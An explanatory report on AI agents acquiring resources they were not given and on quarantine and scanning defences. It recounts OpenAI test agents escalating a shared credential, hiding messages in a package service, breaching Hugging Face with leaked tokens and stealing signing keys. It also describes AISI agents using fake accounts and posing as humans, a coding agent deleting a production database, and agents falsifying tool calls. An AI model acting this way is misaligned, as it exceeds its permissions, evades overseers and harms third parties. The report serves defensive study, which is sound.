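Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

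### One credential for many sandboxes

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a program from JFrog that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet, and gave many sandboxes the same credential for it.

In May, agents began using Artifactory to leave notes for one another. In the first note, an agent asked for a file it couldn't reach. The credential let an agent write files where others could read them, so this took no hacking. This is a simple case of the confinement problem, since programs that share a service can usually communicate through it. A capability check could have caught this before OpenAI issued the credential, but only if it covered what two sandboxes could do together. In a check of one sandbox, the credential would have looked like a way to install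 packages.

On 26 June, agents found a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed credentials and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They had the administrator credential at 20:15, and by 20:37 they had created two accounts of their own with administrator rights. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands on Artifactory itself.

Artifactory returned the new credential directly to the agent, with no step at which it could be quarantined. OpenAI ran the service, so it could have added one, for example by keeping new accounts disabled until a person approved them. But an agent with administrator rights could presumably approve its own accounts, so a separate program would have had to enforce the quarantine by blocking administrative requests from the sandboxes.

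### What removing the credential achieved

OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym agents and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Staff who investigated on 5 July found the extra account and the add-ons, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

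On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the functions the agents had abused. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, an agent reached a public website through it.

The agents also had a new message board by that afternoon. They wrote their messages as folder names, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them creating these folders without logging in. Removing the credential had cut off neither their internet access nor their means of communication, because they still had the resource that mattered, the connection to Artifactory.

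Zhu and Wang's rule that a changed resource goes back into quarantine would have required somebody to check again what a sandbox could do with the rebuilt Artifactory before testing resumed. The check might well have missed the route to the internet, which relied on flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. It would have been more likely to catch the message board, because METR found that creating the folders took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. But the staff who handled the July outage would have had to know to look for it. Another OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand its significance.

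A stronger safeguard would have been to load the packages into Artifactory in advance and then disconnect it from the internet. An agent could not then have used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. However, installations would have failed whenever an agent needed a package that OpenAI had not loaded.

### The leaked tokens

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. They belonged to ordinary users who had exposed them by accident. The agent confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, then posted the tokens on the message board for other agents to use. METR describes the same agent finding two working credentials, and neither source explains the difference.

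Like the shop's contractor key, these tokens reached the agent without passing through a gate. OpenAI could in principle have filtered anything resembling a key out of the pages that reached the sandboxes. However, OpenAI says the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, which suggests that they weren't in their usual form, so such a filter might have missed them.

After that, either OpenAI had to block every route from the sandboxes to Hugging Face, or Hugging Face had to revoke the tokens. The agent's test of the tokens was itself an unauthorised use.

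Agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no successful attempt, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Ordinary sign-up checks may therefore have worked. The leaked tokens let agents avoid these checks because they belonged to existing accounts.

Early on 11 July, agents used their new access to upload a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. That afternoon agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging platform and private network along the way,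 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

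### Somebody else's machine

Agents could reach the internet by sending requests through Artifactory, but this was clumsy. On 9 July they found a better route through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a related test. The application didn't require callers to log in, and agents exploited it to gain full control of the container it ran in. Modal has said that its own platform wasn't compromised.

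The container could run scripts, send authenticated requests to other services and return the results. Agents used it to test Hugging Face tokens, move files and carry out much of the attack. They had also taken a key that let a machine join Hugging Face's private network. On 12 July they used the key to connect the container to that network, then copied source code that the network's protections had kept out of reach.

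The container belonged to a stranger, so OpenAI could only have closed the agents' route to it. METR reports that on 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems and asked Modal to lock them out of the container. Some agents noticed that their keys no longer worked, and one posted a message saying so. OpenAI learned that its agents had been responsible a week after the lockout.

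The companies that accept the credentials revoked them, which worked where OpenAI's controls had failed. But they did so two days after the first servers were breached, and only after somebody had noticed the attack.

### The key material left behind

On 13 July agents stole the key Artifactory used to sign its credentials. Anyone with a signing key can produce new credentials that the service accepts, so revoking old ones doesn't keep that person out. The agents made an administrator's credential and used it to list Artifactory's users and permissions.

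The earlier agents also left the encrypted signing key, the means of decrypting it and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found these materials and produced a new administrator's credential without repeating the theft.

This was perhaps the easiest resource in the incident to quarantine, because OpenAI owned both the storage and the service that accepted the key. If Artifactory had served only files from an approved source, and held anything an agent had written until somebody checked it, the second group wouldn't have found the materials there. Replacing the signing key would have made the materials useless, but OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft.

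An alert at 12:03 on 19 July led to the discovery of the incident. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and gained control of one of its research clusters.

The agents started with two administrator accounts on 26 June and created each additional one with a single request. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used for messages, and shut down six pods (groups of containers that run together on a cluster). Artifactory was later removed from that research environment.

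| Resource | Did it pass through something OpenAI controlled? | What might have held it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory credential | Yes, OpenAI issued it | A check of what several holders could do together |
| Administrator credential and accounts, June | Yes, agents made them in Artifactory | A gate outside Artifactory that blocked administrative requests |
| Internet access, 8 July | Yes, through Artifactory | Disconnecting Artifactory from the internet |
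| Hugging Face tokens | Only the connection used to read and use them | Blocking that connection, or revocation by Hugging Face |
| Container on Modal | Only the connection used to reach it | Blocking that connection, or action by Modal or its customer |
| Leftover signing key | Yes, it was in Artifactory's storage | Holding files that agents wrote, or replacing the key |

The same limit on defence applies to both resources that OpenAI never controlled. Once an agent can reach the open internet, its operator can no longer quarantine what it finds there.

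### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies mostly close the routes agents used to acquire resources. Research systems may now connect only to approved outside addresses. The riskiest tests are barred from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of pages to workflows that need them. Untrusted code from a model must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also trying to ensure that a program can't change the limits on its own network access, and is planting decoys to detect intrusions.

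These measures would probably have made the outside machine and the tokens much harder to reach. They are less effective against credentials created inside the permitted area, such as the administrator's credential in June, and OpenAI relies more on detection for those. It now requires software to monitor the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) whenever it tests or trains its more capable models with tools. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

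That estimate depends on how staff respond to the alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the test continue. Under the new procedure, which addresses this, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Accounts, packages and a deleted database

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the 19 actions occurred in ten of the attempts. Of the seven models tested,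 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The agents in these cases mostly obtained accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a Mythos 5 agent that opened several GitHub accounts and used them to offer malicious code to a real software project. It submitted the code from one account and vouched for it from another, posing as an independent reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet providers and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. Another Mythos 5 agent published its account's credentials so that agents in other runs could use them, and some did.

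AISI had no control between the agents and these providers, so each account worked as soon as it was created. Once again an outside company imposed the hold. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that GitHub suspended the accounts and that an agent then appealed while posing as a human. A provider that lifts suspensions in response to a persuasive message would have given the agent its account back. The project's developer rejected the malicious code, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. Herald Business reports that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories, though AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

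On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar problems in its own testing. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. It also reported that Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on the Python Package Index, and that the package ran on 15 systems. The index does not hold new packages before making them available.

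All of these agents were taking hacking tests, but the PocketOS case is closer to everyday work. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database during a routine task. The agent had a problem with its own credentials and used a key it found in an unrelated file. By his account, the company had created the key to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions, so the agent needed no exploit. Checking the key's permissions at the hosting provider would have revealed the danger, but nobody knew the agent had the key until it used it.

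### What incident reports can't show

These accounts can't show how often an agent that finds a key uses it. Incidents become public when an agent has used a key, and there is nothing to report when an agent reads one in an old file and ignores it.

The available figures describe unusual groups. METR found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR looked only at those with some connection to the attack or the board. AISI's figure of ten attempts out of 122, or about 8 per cent, comes from conditions it had deliberately made permissive. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Mythos 5's 17 actions can't be turned into a rate without the number of attempts for each model.

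The reports also can't show what would have happened under a quarantine, and nobody has rerun the incident to find out. If OpenAI had blocked the container on Modal, the agents might have been stuck with Artifactory, or they might have found another machine within hours. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which one. If those agents had kept running, the damage might have been considerably worse.

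Some of the evidence is also less reliable than the precise times make it seem. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. First accounts of incidents also change, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists corrections that Hugging Face later made to the length of the attack, the datasets involved and the role of third parties.

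### Controlled tests of acquisition

Controlled tests can give rates because the testers know how many attempts there were. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, is the main controlled test of acquiring resources. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering the four parts of autonomous replication. In the part on obtaining resources, a model may have to rent a machine from a simulated cloud provider or pass an identity check. Many of the outside services are simulated so that a successful model doesn't acquire anything real.

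Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. The number fell to nine when only the hardest version of each task was counted. Models could already rent machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

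According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. The models that scored about 60 per cent are much weaker than the ones in the July incidents, so that figure is best treated as a minimum for current models.

RepliBench tests whether a model can acquire resources when told to. In July, nobody asked the agents to acquire anything, and they did so because they were stuck. A model could score highly on RepliBench and never take a resource without permission, while a weaker one could do real damage with a key from a file, as happened at PocketOS. A high score is a reason for an operator to expect that an agent has more ways to acquire resources, but it is not an estimate of how often the agent will use them.

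Testing one model at a time would miss how agents built on each other's work in the attack on Hugging Face. One found the tokens, another got commands to run on the servers, and agents that joined later started with everything that earlier ones had posted. METR thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

### Teaching models not to acquire more than they need

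Quarantine would matter much less if models could be relied on to take only what their tasks require. Training them to do this is attractive because the habit would apply wherever they operate, even to a leaked token on a public website, where the operator has no checkpoint.

The main developers have published norms of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out aims including "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic lists "not seeking to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways" among the behaviours it wants. Since the incident, OpenAI has said it is building training environments to teach models to "stay within their original task and permissions", even after they discover exposed credentials.

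The passage in the Model Spec forbids accumulating resources as an end in itself, which leaves a gap, because the agents in July mostly sought tokens and machines as a means of passing a test. "No more than the task needs" has a similar weakness, because almost anything can count as necessary when an agent's task is impossible. OpenAI's newer wording is better on this point because it refers to permissions as well as to the task, and an agent can need a key without having permission to use it.

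A model may also know the norm and break it. One OpenAI agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, so the training had some effect.

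*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the AISI test. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also often justified an attack by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other developers showed similar results. Asking a model whether it would misuse a resource is therefore a poor substitute for controlling the resource.

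Training may cause part of the problem. OpenAI found that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Some of this probing had produced correct answers, and training had rewarded it. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which would remove one of the main pressures to acquire resources.

The most encouraging evidence for norms comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident. The company measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the bare instructions the company uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the product set-up. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying counts. It attributes the result to the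 ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the set-up for Codex, its coding agent, in another.

The experiment changed both the instructions and the software, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't test training, because the improvement came from those changes rather than from the model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the models themselves have improved. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or the models noticing they were being tested.

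Even a true 100-fold reduction might not be enough for an operator with many agents. If 20,000 agents are running and one in ten would otherwise misuse a key it found, 20 would still do so after the reduction. In July a single agent found the Hugging Face tokens, and the others only had to read its message to get them.

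## How well checks reveal what a resource can do

A capability check can pass a harmful resource or flag a harmless one. Its detection rate is the share of harmful resources it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. An operator needs to know both, because a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that a monitoring program designed for servers flagged harmful and harmless sessions alike, because the agent's ordinary behaviour triggered its default rules.

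### Four kinds of check

The quickest check is to read the permissions a resource declares. If a photo-resizing skill asks to run shell commands, the shop can reject it at once. But many skills declare very little. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched ClawHub's skills for signs of privileged access, such as network use or reading passwords. Only 450 of about 154,000 signs came from declared fields, and the rest came from the skills' text. A declaration also might not restrict what a skill can do. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent's own settings determine what can run, whatever tools a skill lists.

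Static analysis examines code and instructions without running them. It can cover parts of a program that a test run never reaches, but it needs access to the code, and no algorithm can be right about every program. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on 200 skills, of which researchers had judged 63 vulnerable, a label that covers careless code as well as malicious code. Simple text patterns found 91 per cent of the vulnerable skills, but 29 per cent of the skills they flagged were not vulnerable. Adding a language model to consider the context cut that share to 13 per cent, but also lowered the share of vulnerable skills found to 83 per cent.

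Running a resource in an isolated environment shows what it does. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that combines static analysis with test runs. The program found 120 of 130 vulnerable MCP servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others. The flaws in the vulnerable servers were accidental, though, and malicious code can be written to avoid detection during a test. The isolation also has to be in place before the check begins. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that one scanner, mcp-scan, has to launch a server to examine it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is complete.

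Finally, a person or a second model can review the resource. Reviewers can judge whether what it can do suits its purpose, which matters because a backup program and a program that steals data may both copy every file. But review is slow, and reviewers disagree.

### What the detectors in MalTool caught

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested six detectors that rely mainly on static analysis or known malware. One set of samples had 1,300 small malicious programs, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as stealing files or deleting records. Another had 5,727 real agent tools with a harmful function added. To measure false alarms, they used 1,147 code repositories containing ordinary tools. Averaging their results across behaviours and repositories gives:

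| Detector | Small malicious programs caught | Altered real tools caught | Ordinary repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

VirusTotal did badly, probably because it mostly recognises known malware and these programs were new. Detection rates also varied widely between behaviours. Cisco's scanner caught 99 of the 100 small programs that misused credentials but none of those that hijacked the computer's processor.

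The higher detection rates for altered tools are partly misleading, because a detector that flags most ordinary repositories would have flagged many of these tools before anyone added a harmful function. The flags on ordinary tools seem to be false alarms, since two of the researchers inspected 200 of those tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

### Poisoned descriptions and isolated planning

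A code scanner can't catch a tool whose danger lies in its description. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to transfer money between accounts. The description of a backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address first, and the agent does so with an ordinary email tool, without calling the backup tool.

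One way to catch this is to scan for descriptions that mention other tools. Shi and colleagues point out that hostile text can steer an agent without naming a tool, and that some mentions are legitimate, such as an instruction to verify the user's identity before a transfer. Their defence, Tool-Guard, checks what the agent tries to do instead:

1. The agent proposes a call to the email tool.
2. Tool-Guard checks whether the call fits the user's request, and whether details such as the address come from the request or from earlier results.
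3. The call fails the check, so Tool-Guard blocks it and moves the email tool to a separate list.
4. The agent plans again, once seeing only the tools on that list and once seeing only the others.

Shi and colleagues' quarantined list holds the email tool, which the agent nearly misused, while the poisoned tool stays with the others. The agent no longer sees the email tool and the hostile description together, so the description can't steer it towards sending the email. The agent can still use the tools on the list.

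The researchers tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 76 tools, after poisoning about 40 per cent of the tools. The attack succeeded fairly often against five existing defences but almost never against Tool-Guard. An agent with Tool-Guard processed about 1.5 times as much text as an unprotected one, and the researchers report that the defence didn't block legitimate work. The comparison with the existing defences used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

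### Different scanners on the same skills

Scanners often disagree because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly uses a language model to examine a skill's instructions and permissions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 82 per cent of those were flagged by only one.

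ClawHub's review classed 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. VirusTotal is good at finding known malware in a skill's files, whereas SkillSpector mostly warns about excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. These counts don't give true detection rates, because ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had been given the scanners' results.

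Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They marked any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, a broader test than malice. The scanner based on a language model caught 61 per cent of these skills and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the rest. The static scanner caught 22 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent, while VirusTotal caught 25 per cent and wrongly flagged 15 per cent. Among skills that no scanner flagged, 24 per cent deserved review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so rates across the whole registry may differ.

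Some scanners do much better on benchmarks of deliberately malicious skills. Gandhi and colleagues report that their own scanner caught 95.9 per cent of the harmful skills in a set of 556 cases, with 4.2 per cent false alarms. A rival, SkillSieve, caught 55.4 per cent, with 0.6 per cent false alarms. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), three other scanners detected 9, 84 and 98 per cent of malicious skills, and the published counts imply false-alarm rates of roughly 21, 64 and 23 per cent respectively. Knowing that a registry scans its skills is therefore not very informative without knowing which scanner it uses.

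### How accurate reviewers are

In the study by Liu and colleagues, two security researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each of the 200 skills. They disagreed about 34, mostly because the code could have been either legitimate or an attack, and settled these with a third researcher. Ordinary users would presumably do worse, especially if they had approval fatigue.

Model reviewers are faster but not fully consistent. When Liu and colleagues ran their model three times on the same skills, 94.5 per cent of the verdicts were identical. Agreement was 91 per cent when they reworded the instructions.

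Detection also depends on how a model reads a skill. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a model that judged each skill as a whole caught 81 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, while a method that first picked out suspicious passages caught 109. The gap was largest for skills that disguised their purpose. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods caught, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

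A second review can remove many false alarms. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner compares each suspected problem with the skill's text and code before reporting it. In their tests, this step cut the false-alarm rate from 33.5 to 4.6 per cent while detection stayed at 96 per cent. When they ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings.

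### Checking combinations

Most scanners examine one skill at a time, so they can miss skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Gandhi and colleagues also tested a check for such combinations on 1,325 sets of skills, 267 of them risky. Fixed rules that traced shared files and calls between skills found 146 of the risky sets (55 per cent) and raised no false alarms. Adding a language model to suggest further connections raised detection to 99 per cent but falsely flagged 7 per cent of the safe sets. Comparing each suggestion with the evidence cut false alarms to 2.4 per cent but lowered detection to 95 per cent.

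They found two dangerous combinations among the 1,587 GitHub skills. One paired a skill that retrieves past conversations with one that posts messages on Slack, much like the shop's combination of a customer database key and an email account. The scanner covers only skills, so an operator would still have to work out what a skill could do with the agent's keys and accounts.

### Resources that behave differently later

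A resource can pass a test and do harm later, as malware has done for decades. The Michelangelo virus of the early 1990s destroyed data only on 6 March, so a test on any other day would have missed the damage. Some malware checks whether it is running in a test environment, or waits until an automated test is likely to have ended. In 2018 somebody hid code in a component of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. The code worked only when a developer used the package to build a particular Bitcoin wallet.

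Agent tools can do the same. Some of the 11 vulnerable skills that Liu and colleagues' scanner missed had code that ran only under specific conditions, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) lists skills with hidden triggers among the threats that researchers study. A tool that runs on its provider's server could also respond differently to an inspector than to a customer. MalTool doesn't measure how well detectors handle such behavior, because the functions that Hu and colleagues added to real tools ran every time the tool was called.

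Longer testing increases confidence only about the conditions tested. If a tool behaves well in 300 independent runs, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in no more than 1 per cent of runs under the same conditions. The tool could still contain a trigger that makes it misbehave on a later date or for a customer the test didn't include.

Operators therefore usually check resources again after release and limit what the resources can do. Resources change often, and a new check can catch the changes. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a turnover of 41.6 per cent in three days among MCP servers on the public internet. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examines changes that are harder to notice, using a scanner that looks for servers that install other software without specifying a fixed version. Of 42 such findings checked by hand, 39 were correct.

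A new check still can't find a trigger that hasn't fired and that the inspector doesn't recognise. Limits can still help, because blocking a tool's network connection works whenever the trigger fires. The photo-resizing tool could still damage the photographs, so the shop should keep copies.

### Why most flagged resources may be harmless

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 resources, of which 1 per cent are harmful. The check catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, so it flags 80 harmful resources and 495 harmless ones. Only about 14 per cent of the 575 flagged resources are harmful.

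Harmful resources may be even rarer than that. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a search of 98,380 skills that identified 4,287 as suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious by examining their behaviour. That is about 0.16 per cent, though the search may have missed some. For 100,000 skills with this share of malicious ones, the measured rates would give:

| Check | Harmful skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flagged skills that are harmful |
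|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 153 of 160 | About 4,200 | 3.5% |
| SkillSieve | 89 of 160 | About 600 | 13% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, using its rates for MalTool's small programs | 48 of 160 | About 610 | 7% |
| Any of MalTool's six detectors, on the same basis | 119 of 160 | About 65,500 | 0.2% |

These are only illustrations, since the rates come from benchmarks, the last two from tests on other kinds of tool. But they show why false alarms matter so much when harmful resources are rare. SkillSieve misses far more than Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, but its flags are more likely to be right. The six MalTool detectors together do barely better than picking skills at random.

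A scanner with very few false alarms can do much better. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that a scan of about 150,000 skills flagged 620, and that human reviewers confirmed 400 of those as malicious. These figures don't show how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

Flags are useful even when most of them are wrong. In the first example, a flagged resource is about 14 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only 0.2 per cent of unflagged resources are harmful. A flag is therefore a good reason to keep a resource in quarantine for a second check, but a poor reason to reject it outright. Flags are also more often right during an attack, because more of the resources are harmful. If 12 per cent of skills were harmful, as Koi Security reported for ClawHub, about 69 per cent of those flagged by the check in the first example would be harmful.

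### Credentials and accounts

None of these studies tested checks on credentials or accounts, and their error rates probably don't apply to those checks. An inspector has to predict what a tool will do, but the company that issued a key can often list exactly what it permits. The rarity of malice also matters less here, because the check looks for permissions the task doesn't need, and those are probably much more common than malice.

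However, the list has to be complete. A cloud key's rights may depend on several policies, and one right may let the holder obtain others. Broad labels can hide important powers, as with PocketOS's web-domain key. A list also covers only the rights the issuer meant to give, so it would not have revealed the Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited.

An inspector can list an account's permissions but can't predict the messages other people will send it. Similarly, listing a machine's role and network routes doesn't show what its software will do.

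### Attackers who adapt

Benchmarks use fixed samples, but an attacker can run an open-source scanner on their own tool and change the tool until it passes before publishing it. A scanner's detection rate may therefore fall once attackers start targeting it. Hu and colleagues note that scanners that read tool descriptions are often vulnerable to this kind of evasion.

Samples collected from real attacks can make a scanner look better than it is. The 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* draws from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns, so a scanner could do well on them by recognising those campaigns. The benchmark adds generated samples to cover other attacks, but these are limited to what researchers thought of and don't show what an attacker would do after seeing the scanner's rules.

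Some researchers test attacks designed to get past their own defence. Shi and colleagues report that Tool-Guard withstood several such attacks. Such tests provide better evidence than a fixed benchmark alone, but researchers who want their defence to work may search less hard for its weaknesses than an attacker would.

Malicious skills already get past deployed checks, whether or not attackers design them to. The *MalSkills* scan found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that said they had security checks. The malicious skills left in a registry are the ones its scanners didn't stop, so rerunning those scanners before releasing a skill to an agent would add little, and an operator would learn more from a different kind of check.

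## What holding resources costs and when it is worth it

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much is lost by quarantining everything an agent acquires. The available figures come from related controls, such as blocking individual actions, asking a person for approval and delaying new software releases. They range from almost no loss to the loss of nearly every task the agent could otherwise do.

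### Lost task success

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, tested a system that filters what an agent reads, checks each tool call, limits which tools the agent can use and undoes changes after an attack. They ran 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, once normally and once under each of five attacks. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, the results were:

| Measure and type of agent | No protection | Written safety instructions only | SafeHarness |
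|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, single agent | 95.3% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Tasks completed, agent with a second model as critic | 86.5% | 91.8% | 77.9% |
| Tasks completed, agent that stores skills in memory | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Attacked tasks completed safely, single agent | 45.6% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| Attacked tasks completed safely, agent with a critic | 48.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Attacked tasks completed safely, agent with memory | 33.9% | 41.9% | 56.5% |

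SafeHarness lowered the single agent's task completion rate by only one percentage point, but it lowered the rate for the agent with a critic by almost nine. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger drop to blocked unsafe actions, since more of the attacked tasks ended safely than with no protection. That probably explains only part of the drop. With written instructions instead, slightly more of the attacked tasks ended safely and the agent completed far more tasks, so SafeHarness presumably blocked some legitimate work too.

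These completion rates are weak evidence of how agents would do on everyday jobs. A task counts as complete if the agent gives a meaningful response, and the right response to 63 per cent of the benchmark's tasks is a refusal. The tools were also simulated, so the agents never had to wait for a real service.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. PACE works out from the user's request what the agent may do, and nothing the model writes can widen that. The researchers compared it with CaMeL, DRIFT and FIDES, which control how information from untrusted sources can influence an agent's actions. The ranges below cover three models:

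| Defence | Success on AgentDojo | Success on AgentDyn | Success on WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63–76% | 63–75% | 79–87% |
| PACE | 60–75% | 61–74% | 92–95% |
| CaMeL | 35–60% | 0–4% | – |
| DRIFT | – | 13–30% | – |
| FIDES | – | – | 0–60% |

A fourth system, Progent, restricts which tools an agent may call. It raised one model's refusal rate from 0.2 to 46 per cent on a benchmark of poisoned tools, and lowered the success rate on another benchmark by at most 1.5 points.

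Li and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and CaMeL's score of zero may mean that it didn't suit the benchmark. They also listed the rivals that stopped the most attacks, a choice that favours strict systems. PACE did much worse in a separate test on a selection of 1,167 cases, where success on the AgentDyn tasks fell from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent. With only the part of PACE that blocks suspicious flows of information, success on those tasks was zero. Adding a check of whether the user's request authorised the call restored some of that success.

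How much a control reduces task success depends heavily on the tasks and on how well somebody has written down what each one permits. Some of the successes lost this way should not have counted in the first place. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks don't fully capture whether an agent stayed within its authority, so an agent that finishes a job with a key it had no right to use would normally count as successful.

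### Human attention

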